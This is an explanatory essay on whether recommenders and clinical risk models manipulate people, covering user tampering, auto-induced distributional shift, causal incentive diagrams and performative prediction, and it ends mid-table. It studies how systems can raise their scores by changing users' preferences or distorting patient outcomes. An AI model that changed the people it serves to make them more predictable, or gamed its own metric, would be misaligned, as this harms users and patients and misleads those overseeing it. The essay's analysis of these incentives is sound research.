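# Manipulation of users and clinicians by task-specific predictive AI systems

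## The systems and what counts as manipulation

A task-specific predictive system is an AI system that does one prediction or ranking job. Recommenders, the kind most people meet, choose or order the items a person sees online, usually by predicting how that person will respond. Clinical decision aids give a doctor or nurse a prediction, an alert or a suggested action for a particular patient. Neither kind needs general intelligence to influence what people watch and buy or what clinicians test for and prescribe. Whether this influence is manipulation depends on how the systems learn, who acts on their outputs, and how one defines the word.

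### A video feed and a sepsis score

When someone watches a video on YouTube, the page recommends others to watch next. A quick first step cuts the catalogue to a few hundred candidates, and a slower model then ranks them. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reduces this kind of ranking to the question of how similar users engaged with similar posts, where engagement means measured use such as clicks, likes and time spent. Engineers build almost no psychology into the model and rely instead on the volume of data. The essay estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Even then, the predictions are poor for any one person, and on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended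 posts.

The simplest way to train such a model is supervised learning, in which engineers adjust the model until its predictions for past examples come close to the known answers. *GoalRank* (2025), a paper on ranking models, gives a typical example. For each list of items that a user saw, the model predicts a response such as watch time, and training minimises the average of (predicted response − observed response)². The platform can then favour whatever has the highest predicted response.

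Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that maximise total reward over time, so it may choose an action that earns little now if more reward follows. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from inside Google, describes a ranker of this kind on YouTube's watch page. The ranker estimates Q(s, a), the long-term value of showing videos in a particular order (a) given the user's situation and the candidate videos (together, the state s). The reward is a formula that stands in for user satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly. Engineers can build the formula from on the order of a hundred signals and combinations, including watch time, survey answers and retention (whether users keep coming back).

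A system is myopic if its training counts only the immediate result of each output. A model that ranks videos by the chance of the next click is myopic because its score does not improve if the user becomes easier to please next week. The company using the model may still consider later results when it chooses which version to use. Google's engineers choose between versions of their ranker by running them on live traffic and comparing business metrics that take days or weeks to come in. Choosing between versions of a myopic ranker this way would also select for later results, even though its training ignores them.

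A recommender system creates a feedback loop when engineers train its next version on logs of how users responded to its recommendations. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, report a mild case at YouTube. Users tend to rate familiar items higher, the model then predicts higher ratings for familiar items, and recommendations become repetitive. YouTube has deployed a fix that divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for items equally familiar to that user. In a live test, the share of watch time going to familiar content fell by 0.63 percentage points and total watch time barely changed. However, the confidence interval printed beside the 0.63 does not contain it, so the reported size of the effect is not very reliable. The loop can occur without any change in users' tastes, because recommending a narrower range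 of videos is enough to produce narrower data. Tastes may change as well. Researchers call any change in a system's input data that its own outputs cause "auto-induced distributional shift".

Hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American health-records company Epic Systems, to predict sepsis. Sepsis is organ failure caused by an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives each emergency or admitted patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. That version is a supervised model, and each health system in the study tuned it on records of its own past inpatients before switching it on. When a score passes a threshold, the system alerts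 staff, who decide whether to examine the patient, order tests, start antibiotics or carry on as before.

Those decisions also become data. Wong and colleagues count a patient as having a suspected infection when the record shows a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics within a set time window, and as having sepsis when there is also organ dysfunction. Clinicians order both the culture and the antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them can help turn a patient into a recorded case. A hospital that retrained the model on such labels would be training it partly on clinicians' reactions to its own alerts.

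Feedback loops can also make a correct warning look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* cautions that retraining on such records may remove a useful signal. These loops tend to be slower in hospitals. Google retrains its ranker in hours, whereas more than 100 health care organisations were still running Epic's original 2018 model in August 2025.

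### Influence, persuasion, nudging

Influence is any change, good or bad, that a system's output causes in a person's beliefs, preferences or choices. Both systems are meant to influence people. A sepsis alert that never changed what anyone did would be useless, and Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that recommenders can spare people an overload of options and may even help them act on aims they already hold. They worry about recommendations that bypass a user's defences and serve someone else's goals.

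Persuasion is usually distinguished from nudging and coercion by its use of reasons that a person can consciously weigh. Nudging changes how a choice is presented to shift behaviour in a predictable direction, without removing options or changing the incentives. Coercion leaves the target only one acceptable option. Ranking is close to a pure nudge, because users can still scroll to the fortieth video. A sepsis alert mixes persuasion and nudging, since it offers a number as a reason and also interrupts the clinician.

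Manipulation is influence that people judge wrongful, but it is hard to say what makes it wrongful. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements, often covertly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. They are writing about general-purpose AI, above all systems that write and converse, which work differently from task-specific predictive systems. A chatbot composes an argument and adapts it to the replies, whereas a ranker selects from what other people have made and a risk model returns a number. Experiments on persuasive chatbots are therefore weak evidence about rankers or risk models.

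### Incentive, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest attempt to clarify the definitions. It finds that existing accounts draw on four features that are each hard to define precisely: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise its reward, or lower its loss, during training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect and on to its reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state. A recommender that maximises the sum of its rewards has such a path, because today's video affects tomorrow's tastes, which affect tomorrow's watch time. Myopic training removes the path through future tastes,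 but a path through the user's current state of mind remains, because a headline that makes somebody angry can win a click at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts that clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous on YouTube when it optimised for click-through rate, before 2012.

The sepsis model has no path of this sort when a hospital tunes it on old records. Training compares its scores with what happened to patients whom doctors have already treated, and no score can change those outcomes. The case is less clear if the hospital retrains the model on records made while its alerts were in use. Even when a model has an incentive to manipulate, it may not learn to do so, because it has too little data or is too weak. It is also possible, though very unlikely, that a model with random settings could behave manipulatively without any incentive.

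Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a precondition for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not accept it. The feed is hard to place on this scale because a user may know that software picks the videos but not what it optimises. Google's own engineers are also becoming less familiar with what it optimises, since Wang and colleagues report that language-model agents now rewrite parts of the reward formula, while engineers supply the initial idea and review the metrics. The sepsis alert is very overt to the clinician, though she may not know why the score is high, and the patient may not know that there is a score. Asking people what they noticed is not a reliable way to measure covertness,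 because they can be mistaken about how a system works and the question itself can lead them to say yes.

For harm, Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual test, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Applying this to a feed requires choosing what to compare it with, such as random recommendations, posts in order of time, a competitor's ranking or no platform at all, and each comparison gives a different result. If people left alone would have drifted to the political left or right anyway, somebody also has to decide whether that drift is the healthy baseline. The test is easier to apply in a hospital, which can compare wards with and without the alert, and almost everyone agrees that avoidable deaths are bad. Definitions of manipulation fit the hospital less well, because they assume that the target of the manipulation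 is the one who suffers, whereas here the clinician is influenced and the patient is hurt.

Some researchers drop the harm condition and count all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn faster, because its whole purpose is to change what pupils believe. The objection is a good one, and it also applies to useful sepsis alerts. The definition determines which system looks suspect. One based on incentive includes the feed but not the alert, while one based on harm can include a bad alert but doesn't settle whether the feed is manipulative.

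### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

In ordinary speech, manipulation is intentional. The philosopher Daniel Susser and his colleagues include intent in their definition, as does *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), which requires influence "intentionally designed to bypass the individual's reasoning". Marcia Baron, also a philosopher, sets a weaker condition, that a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to reach it, but need not be aware of intending to manipulate. Others leave intent out. In *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots, the test is whose objectives the influence mainly serves. One of its examples is a rehabilitation robot that keeps a patient engaged by choosing comfortable exercises and avoiding the harder ones the patient needs.

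The best argument for requiring intent is that a definition without it counts accidents as manipulation. A reinforcement learning system tries out different behaviours, and one trial might happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded without the system ever settling into repeating it. Carroll and colleagues think that calling this manipulation is too lax. They deliberately define "intent" without making any claim about minds. A system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective.

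The main argument on the other side is that even the thin sense is hard to apply. Hal Ashton, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed a test modelled on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The sepsis model fails because it cannot foresee what a doctor will do with a score and gains nothing from it. YouTube's ranker has alternative orderings available, and its logs record what users did next. But it estimates how much reward tends to follow an ordering and produces no separate, readable account of why, so there may be no fact about whether it foresees a change in somebody's tastes. Another test, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, could at least be run as an experiment. It asks whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the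 world differently.

American rules on market manipulation require intent and British rules do not, so both positions are workable. Whether manipulation requires intent matters less for designing recommenders than for assigning blame. A ranker that scores higher by changing users' tastes has the same effect on them whether or not it is called manipulation, and an engineer can remove the incentive without settling that question. For blame, Baron's standard seems to suit companies better than models. A firm that rewards retention and never checks how its ranker achieves it could count as reckless even if nobody there wished to manipulate anyone.

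### Three routes

Unwelcome influence can come about in three quite different ways, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Training can reward a system for influencing users. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that draws users into a very long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on it. A recommender can learn to do this without anyone planning it, as long as the behaviour raises engagement and the training process finds it.

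Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, can lead people to defer to outputs that happen to be wrong. This can happen without any incentive for the model to mislead, since training penalises the errors that cause the harm. Wong and colleagues compared hospitals at the threshold where the sepsis model flags 60% of cases before onset. A clinician who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would be wrong about the other 40% of cases.

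An owner can deliberately use the system to steer people, as the health-records company Practice Fusion did when it took payment from an opioid maker to shape an alert for doctors. In such cases, the intent is clearly the owner's.

These routes need different remedies. Changing training so that it no longer rewards influencing people won't stop a doctor from trusting a prediction too much, or an owner from seeking that influence deliberately. The routes can also overlap. If a company chooses to reward a ranker for retaining users, with a fair idea of how it will influence them to stay, the case falls somewhere between an unplanned result of training and deliberate design.

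## Why a system that only predicts can gain by changing people

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. Later papers cite the version of this argument in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on controlling AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Social media companies typically design their post-selection software to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell thinks this software does better by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by learning what they like. It can then show them items they are likely to click on. He describes these algorithms as ones that "aren't particularly intelligent". He writes that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense, though he allows that some articles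 may draw clicks from die-hard centrists just as reliably.

### Two ways to lower an error

Suppose that a user clicks on a post with probability p and the system predicts q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if she clicks and q² if she does not, so the expected error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Better prediction reduces only the (q − p)² part of the expected error, which reaches zero when q equals p. The rest, p(1 − p), depends on how likely the user is to click. The lowest possible expected error is 0.25 for a user who clicks half the time and 0.09 for one who clicks nine times in ten. A company that already models its users well therefore has little left to gain from better predictions, but raising a user's click probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut the error by nearly two thirds.

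But a falling error doesn't prove that anybody has changed. Suppose the 0.5 user clicks with probability 0.9 in the evening and 0.1 in the morning, and visits equally often at both times. A model that takes the time of day into account gets its error down to 0.09 without any change in the user. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

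Maximising accuracy is also different from maximising clicks. A user who clicks one time in ten is as easy to predict as one who clicks nine times in ten, so a system with accuracy as its only goal would gain as much by making people less interested as by making them more interested. Russell is writing about systems that maximise clicks, which benefit from predictable users because the system chooses what to show. A user who clicks on politics and sport with probability 0.5 each yields an average of 0.5 clicks per post. A user who clicks on politics with probability 0.9 and sport with probability 0.1 has the same average interest, but yields 0.9 clicks per post if the system shows only politics.

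Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, add that some tastes may be easier to satisfy because more content exists for them. They also observe that standard engagement measures neither reward nor penalize a change in preferences itself. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well as long as she stayed engaged.

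### Shifts that a system causes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's data caused by its own behaviour, as distinct from changes that would happen anyway. If a crash predictor trained on summer driving is used on snowy roads, the distributional shift comes from the weather. The shift is auto-induced when a collision alert makes drivers brake and crashes become rarer.

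Nobody would object to that alert, and Krueger and colleagues stress that auto-induced shifts are not bad in themselves. They object when a system improves its score in a way its designers never intended. The designers of a news recommender want accurate predictions about the readers they have. If the system becomes accurate by changing those readers, Krueger and colleagues call this a form of cheating, even though the designers specified only the goal, not how to reach it.

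Such a shift can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of a platform's users click with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.9. The lowest achievable average squared error is 0.17. If the 0.5 users get annoyed and leave, it falls to 0.09, even though the remaining users have not changed. Krueger and colleagues call a change in who uses the service "covariate shift", and a change in what a given kind of user likes "concept shift". Their example of covariate shift is an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Their example of concept shift comes from experiments in which seeing a false news story once made people more likely to believe it later. If a platform's users become more extreme on average, either kind of shift could be the cause, but only concept shift involves influence on the people who stayed.

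### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues also define four terms for describing incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* when the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given unlimited capacity and training, would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. It is *pursued* when the learner actually behaves that way.

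A model would score better on a test if it had memorised the answers, so it has an incentive to memorise them. Engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data. Similarly, a recommender has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, and a myopic training method hides this incentive because it ignores how today's posts affect next month's audience. A method that takes later effects into account reveals the incentive, but the system may still not drive those users away. Working out which posts would do so could be too hard, or there may be easier ways to improve its predictions.

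Russell's argument shows that a system has an incentive to change people's tastes whenever those tastes can change and some serve its objective better than others. Russell goes on to write as if the algorithms had already acted on this incentive, listing among the consequences the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. The argument can't support those claims, which would need evidence about what real platforms learned to do and how that affected their users. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism, though he still writes that the algorithms will learn to manipulate people.

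Krueger and colleagues think that hiding an incentive to change people is often better than rewarding a system for keeping them as they are, because people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### When patience pays

Suppose a recommender makes ten recommendations to a user, each about topic A or topic B. She clicks on A with probability 0.5 and on B with probability 0.4. But people like B more as they see more of it, and after three showings she clicks on it with probability 0.8.

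| | Expected clicks, steps 1–3 | Expected clicks, steps 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show A | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Always show B | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.4 and picks A every time. A far-sighted system picks B, giving up 0.3 clicks over the first three steps to gain 2.1 over the next seven. Looking five steps ahead is enough to favour B, since the two policies' totals are equal after four. Reinforcement learning systems usually multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay, so that γ = 0 makes a system fully myopic and γ = 1 counts later rewards in full. In this example, the system picks B if γ is above about 0.64.

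To find the better policy, the system has to try B often enough to learn what follows. It could do this with just a table in which each row stands for a situation, such as "B shown three times, seven steps left", and holds the average number of clicks that followed each choice. In that row, the average settles near 5.6 for continuing with B and near 3.5 for switching to A and staying there. Earlier rows count these later clicks too, so B eventually has a higher average than A at the first step. The table records only what the system showed and what the user clicked, and has no entry for her taste.

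Topic B could be conspiracy theories or beginner's Spanish. The table would look the same, and so would the score.

### Drawing the path

Causal influence diagrams are a formal version of the action-to-reward diagrams described earlier. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for what the system chooses. Chance nodes (called structure nodes in the paper), usually circles, stand for facts about the world, such as a user's opinion. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, stand for what the system maximises. An arrow into a chance or utility node means a direct causal effect, while an arrow into a decision node means that the system knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses. Since loops are not allowed, an opinion that changes over time needs a separate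 node for each moment.

The diagrams help to identify what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has this incentive over a variable X if its effect on X, considered separately from its other effects, would change its expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to utility. In their example of a recommender, the path runs from the posts it shows, through the user's influenced opinions, to the clicks. They suggest that posts that induce strong emotions might benefit the system because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

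A diagram can allow an incentive that the system doesn't have. Suppose three showings of B had raised its click probability only to 0.45. The diagram would have the same path, but always showing A would win by 5 clicks to 4.35. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and that it depends on already knowing the causal relationships. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) also warns that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. An engineer who removed the path through political opinions but left one through channel subscriptions might get much the same recommendations.

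Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw the diagram for a recommender that maximises reward over time. They start with what the system can observe: a state that records recent recommendations and clicks, the next recommendation, the resulting state and the reward. They then show that this leaves out users' interests, which also affect what they click on. In their example, Alice and Bob are students with new accounts who were recommended the same three articles on student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

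So Kasirzadeh and Evans add a node, θ, for the interests and opinions that a user's recorded behaviour does not capture. Opinions affect what the user does next, and what the user reads affects later opinions. This creates the path

recommendation now → hidden opinions at the next step → recorded behaviour after that → reward.

Another, harmless path goes directly from the recommendation to recorded behaviour and then to reward. The designers want this path, where the system shows something good and the user clicks. But a click counts the same towards the reward whichever path led to it.

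In Kasirzadeh and Evans's formal definitions, user tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some step, meaning that it can affect them and that doing so would raise its expected reward. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

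The ten-step example shows how the second definition works. If showing B had no effect on tastes, B would stay at 0.4 and a far-sighted system would learn to show A. Because showing B does change tastes, the system learns to show B instead, so it exploits user tampering. The myopic system doesn't, because it would show A in either case. The definition doesn't require harm or covertness, so a far-sighted system that learned to give people a strong taste for beginner's Spanish would also count. It identifies a mechanism without settling whether using it is wrong. The definition is also hard to apply to a live platform, because nobody can retrain YouTube's ranker in a world where videos don't affect tastes, though a researcher can remove that effect in a simulation.

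Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish this from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is calculated. Here the reward function stays as the designers wrote it, but the system changes how likely the user is to click.

### Selection without understanding

A system does not need general intelligence to gain by changing people. If its outputs can affect what people do later, it needs only a score that depends on their behaviour and a process that keeps whatever scores well. The process needs no model of anyone's mind and no plan to deceive, just as bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without understanding chemistry. Averaging was enough for the table in the ten-step example to find a way to influence people, though general intelligence would presumably help a system find subtler ways.

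*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains more exactly where the apparent purpose comes from. It applies the test mentioned earlier, counting a system as an agent if it would adapt when its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The paper treats most reinforcement learning systems the same way. Once training is over, the policy is fixed and will not adapt, but the training process would have produced another policy in another environment. On this view, a finished ranker can steer people even if an engineer searches it and finds no plan to change them.

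In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted Russell's argument in principle but doubted that it described current systems. zdgroff argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would be obscured by noise and by the larger gains from showing people what they already like.

Noise is less of an obstacle on large platforms because they have so many users. If a user clicks about half the time, the number of clicks in ten steps has a standard deviation of about 1.6. A comparison with 400,000 users in each group would then detect a difference of 0.01 clicks per user about four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level. Larger gains elsewhere are a stronger objection. If better guesses about today's tastes bring in far more clicks than slowly changing those tastes, selection will mostly favour better guesses.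 How the two compare on a real platform is an empirical question.

A commenter on the post, reallyeli, proposed a simpler explanation for extreme content in feeds, which is that people click on it. A system that maximises clicks would show it for that reason alone, and people might become more extreme as a by-product. In the ten-step example, this would be like starting B at 0.6 instead of 0.4. Myopic and far-sighted systems would both choose B from the first step, tastes would move to 0.8 either way, and neither system would be exploiting user tampering. Making the system more myopic would change nothing, so this case needs a different remedy. Observing that a platform promotes extreme content isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. To test them, the commenter suggested offering a system one item that is very likely to get a click and another that is less likely to, but that polarises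 the people who click on it. This is close to the choice between A and B.

### Short-sighted systems and old logs

Short-sightedness and training on old logs can both hide a recommender's incentive to change people, but neither is as dependable as it looks. A myopic system chooses A in the ten-step example, and if its developers train it on old logs, it never experiments on anyone. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been myopic, but they described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend.

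A myopic system can change people without any incentive to do so. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a common kind of recommender, the contextual bandit, which assumes each user's tastes are fixed and estimates them as a set of numbers. In the model, however, users' tastes change in response to what they see. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) finds a similar effect in a simulated feed. An accurate recommender shows people the same topic more often, which makes their tastes drift faster.

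A myopic system can also end up with the far-sighted policy by accident. Suppose the logs come from two earlier versions, one that always showed A and one that always showed B, and the new model ignores how often each person has already seen a topic. Over ten steps, B got an average of 0.68 clicks per showing and A got 0.5. A model that looks only at the next click will choose B, because B's average combines clicks from people who are new to B and people who have come to like it. By the logic of Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, this would be user tampering, since the model would have learned to choose A from the same training if tastes were fixed. Krueger and colleagues describe a related mechanism in a fully myopic learning algorithm, whose current choices were correlated with its earlier ones and so were credited with the earlier choices' results.

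Old logs can also carry influence in another way. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user. Kenton and colleagues reply that if developers build this model from the past behaviour of people whom recommendations had already influenced, its predictions will include that influence. A system that maximises predicted clicks may then favour the posts that cause it. Everitt and colleagues had already cautioned that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effects of earlier posts, so the disagreement is mostly about the diagrams. Kenton and colleagues note that the same diagram fits both the safe design and the unsafe one, and conclude that this casts doubt on work that relies on such diagrams, including an earlier version of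 Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper. The doubt seems more serious for anyone who uses a diagram to certify that no worrying path exists than for Kasirzadeh and Evans, who mainly use one to show that such a path does exist.

The best reply to the objection is the earlier point about Google's ranker, that choosing between versions also selects for later results. Suppose a company has two myopic rankers, one of which favours B through a quirk of its design. The company tries each on a group of users, counts clicks over ten steps, and keeps the one that favours B because it gets 6.8 clicks and the other gets 5. Both rankers optimise only for the next click, but the company chose between them by their results over ten steps. If it chooses by user retention over several weeks, it is likewise selecting for long-term results, however short the training horizon. The chosen ranker may then look like good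 short-term design, because users who have come to like B now click on it with probability 0.8, and a myopic ranker retrained on those users would choose B too.

Krueger and colleagues study an automated form of this selection called population-based training. Many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner can be optimising only its immediate performance, yet the copying still favours learners whose earlier outputs improved their later performance. In their experiments, adding this outer loop was enough to reveal incentives that stayed hidden under ordinary training, even though the performance measure was the same.

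Selection by people is usually much weaker than this. A company that compares five versions can't discover a strategy that none of the five contains, and a two-week test will miss an effect that takes a year to appear. Because Google's comparisons last days or weeks, they would favour habits that form quickly over slow changes in outlook. But the comparisons never stop, and each winner becomes the starting point for the next round, so small advantages can accumulate.

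### How much can a few actions do?

A sceptic might doubt that a recommender could change anyone much, because it only puts items in order and cannot make or answer arguments.

A system with only a few possible actions may still be able to change people, because small choices add up. The simulated recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper can only show a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article, yet it learned to polarise its simulated users over a series of recommendations. Thirty recommendations allow 3³⁰ different sequences, or about 206 trillion, though most would have nearly the same effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, based on studies of people who saw opposing political views on social media. Their result therefore shows that three actions are enough if one of them moves people in a direction that helps the system meet its objective, but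 not that real recommenders have such an action.

A better reply is that most of the persuasion comes from the items a recommender shows. People wrote the articles and made the videos, often to change minds, and the recommender only has to choose among them. Its task is narrow, but it can show anything in the catalogue. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter on zdgroff's post, argued that news channels plainly change what their audiences want and believe, so an algorithm that directs people to one channel or another will too.

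The objection is stronger for a clinical risk model, which has no such catalogue to choose from. The sepsis model produces only a number, and the clinician who sees it can also examine the patient. A model tuned on old records also gains nothing by making patients or clinicians easier to predict.

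## Medical predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Clinicians act on risk scores, so a score can change what happens to a patient even if training never rewarded the model for changing outcomes. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it predicts that the borrower is likely to default, and the higher interest makes default more likely.

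### Fulfilled and defeated forecasts

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts hospital models that predict readmission with models that predict death. Readmission models estimate how likely a patient is to return soon after going home, and a high score is self-defeating if it leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient well. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a mortality model gave a patient a high chance of death, and the patient dies as a result, the prediction is self-fulfilling.

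*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example of a self-fulfilling prediction involving ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell from its records whether it would now save them.

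That patient might have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. The two look the same in the records, so a hospital that always withholds treatment from patients predicted to die can't learn from their deaths whether the predictions were right.

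Self-defeating predictions cause the opposite problem, as with the blood-pressure warnings that looked like false alarms because staff had acted on them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published hospital model. They altered the data as if clinicians had treated some of the patients the model flagged and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's AUC measures how well it ranks people who have an outcome above those who do not. It fell as treatment became more common and more effective, even though the model had not changed.

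### Stable and optimal models

Supervised learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write D(θ) for the distribution of patients and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a patient's features and outcome, and ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if its use produces data on which no other model has a lower error. Retraining a stable model on those data gives the same model. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce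 provide no evidence against them, even if a different model would do better once in use.

A coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues, restated here in medical terms, shows the difference. Suppose half of a ward's patients have a bad scan and half have a good one. Without a model, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would die. The model predicts a risk of death of 0.5 + θ after a bad scan and 0.5 − θ after a good one. Staff then shift their efforts towards patients with better forecasts, so the actual risks become 0.6 + 0.2θ and 0.4 − 0.2θ.

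| Model | θ | Predicted risk after a bad scan | Actual risk after a bad scan | Performative risk (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.0% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

Repeated retraining moves θ from 0.1 to 0.12, then to 0.124, and eventually to the stable value of 0.125. The optimal model, meaning the one that is best for the model's score and not for the patients, makes exaggerated predictions. These are further from the true risks, but they push those risks towards the extremes, where outcomes are easier to predict. The same p(1 − p) effect rewards a recommender for having predictable users. Under the optimal model, more patients with bad scans die and fewer with good scans do, but these changes affect the formula only through the prediction error.

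Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is suitably curved and smooth and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Hospitals that use a score threshold to decide treatment can violate the last condition. In the ECMO example, a change in score from 9% to 10% could decide whether a patient gets the treatment.

### Harm that raises the AUC

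Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine when a model can harm patients and still look accurate after it is put into use. In their main example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

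Some invented numbers show what happens to the AUC. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours.

| | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 50 | 110 | 0.55 |
| Only slow tumours treated | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0.65 |

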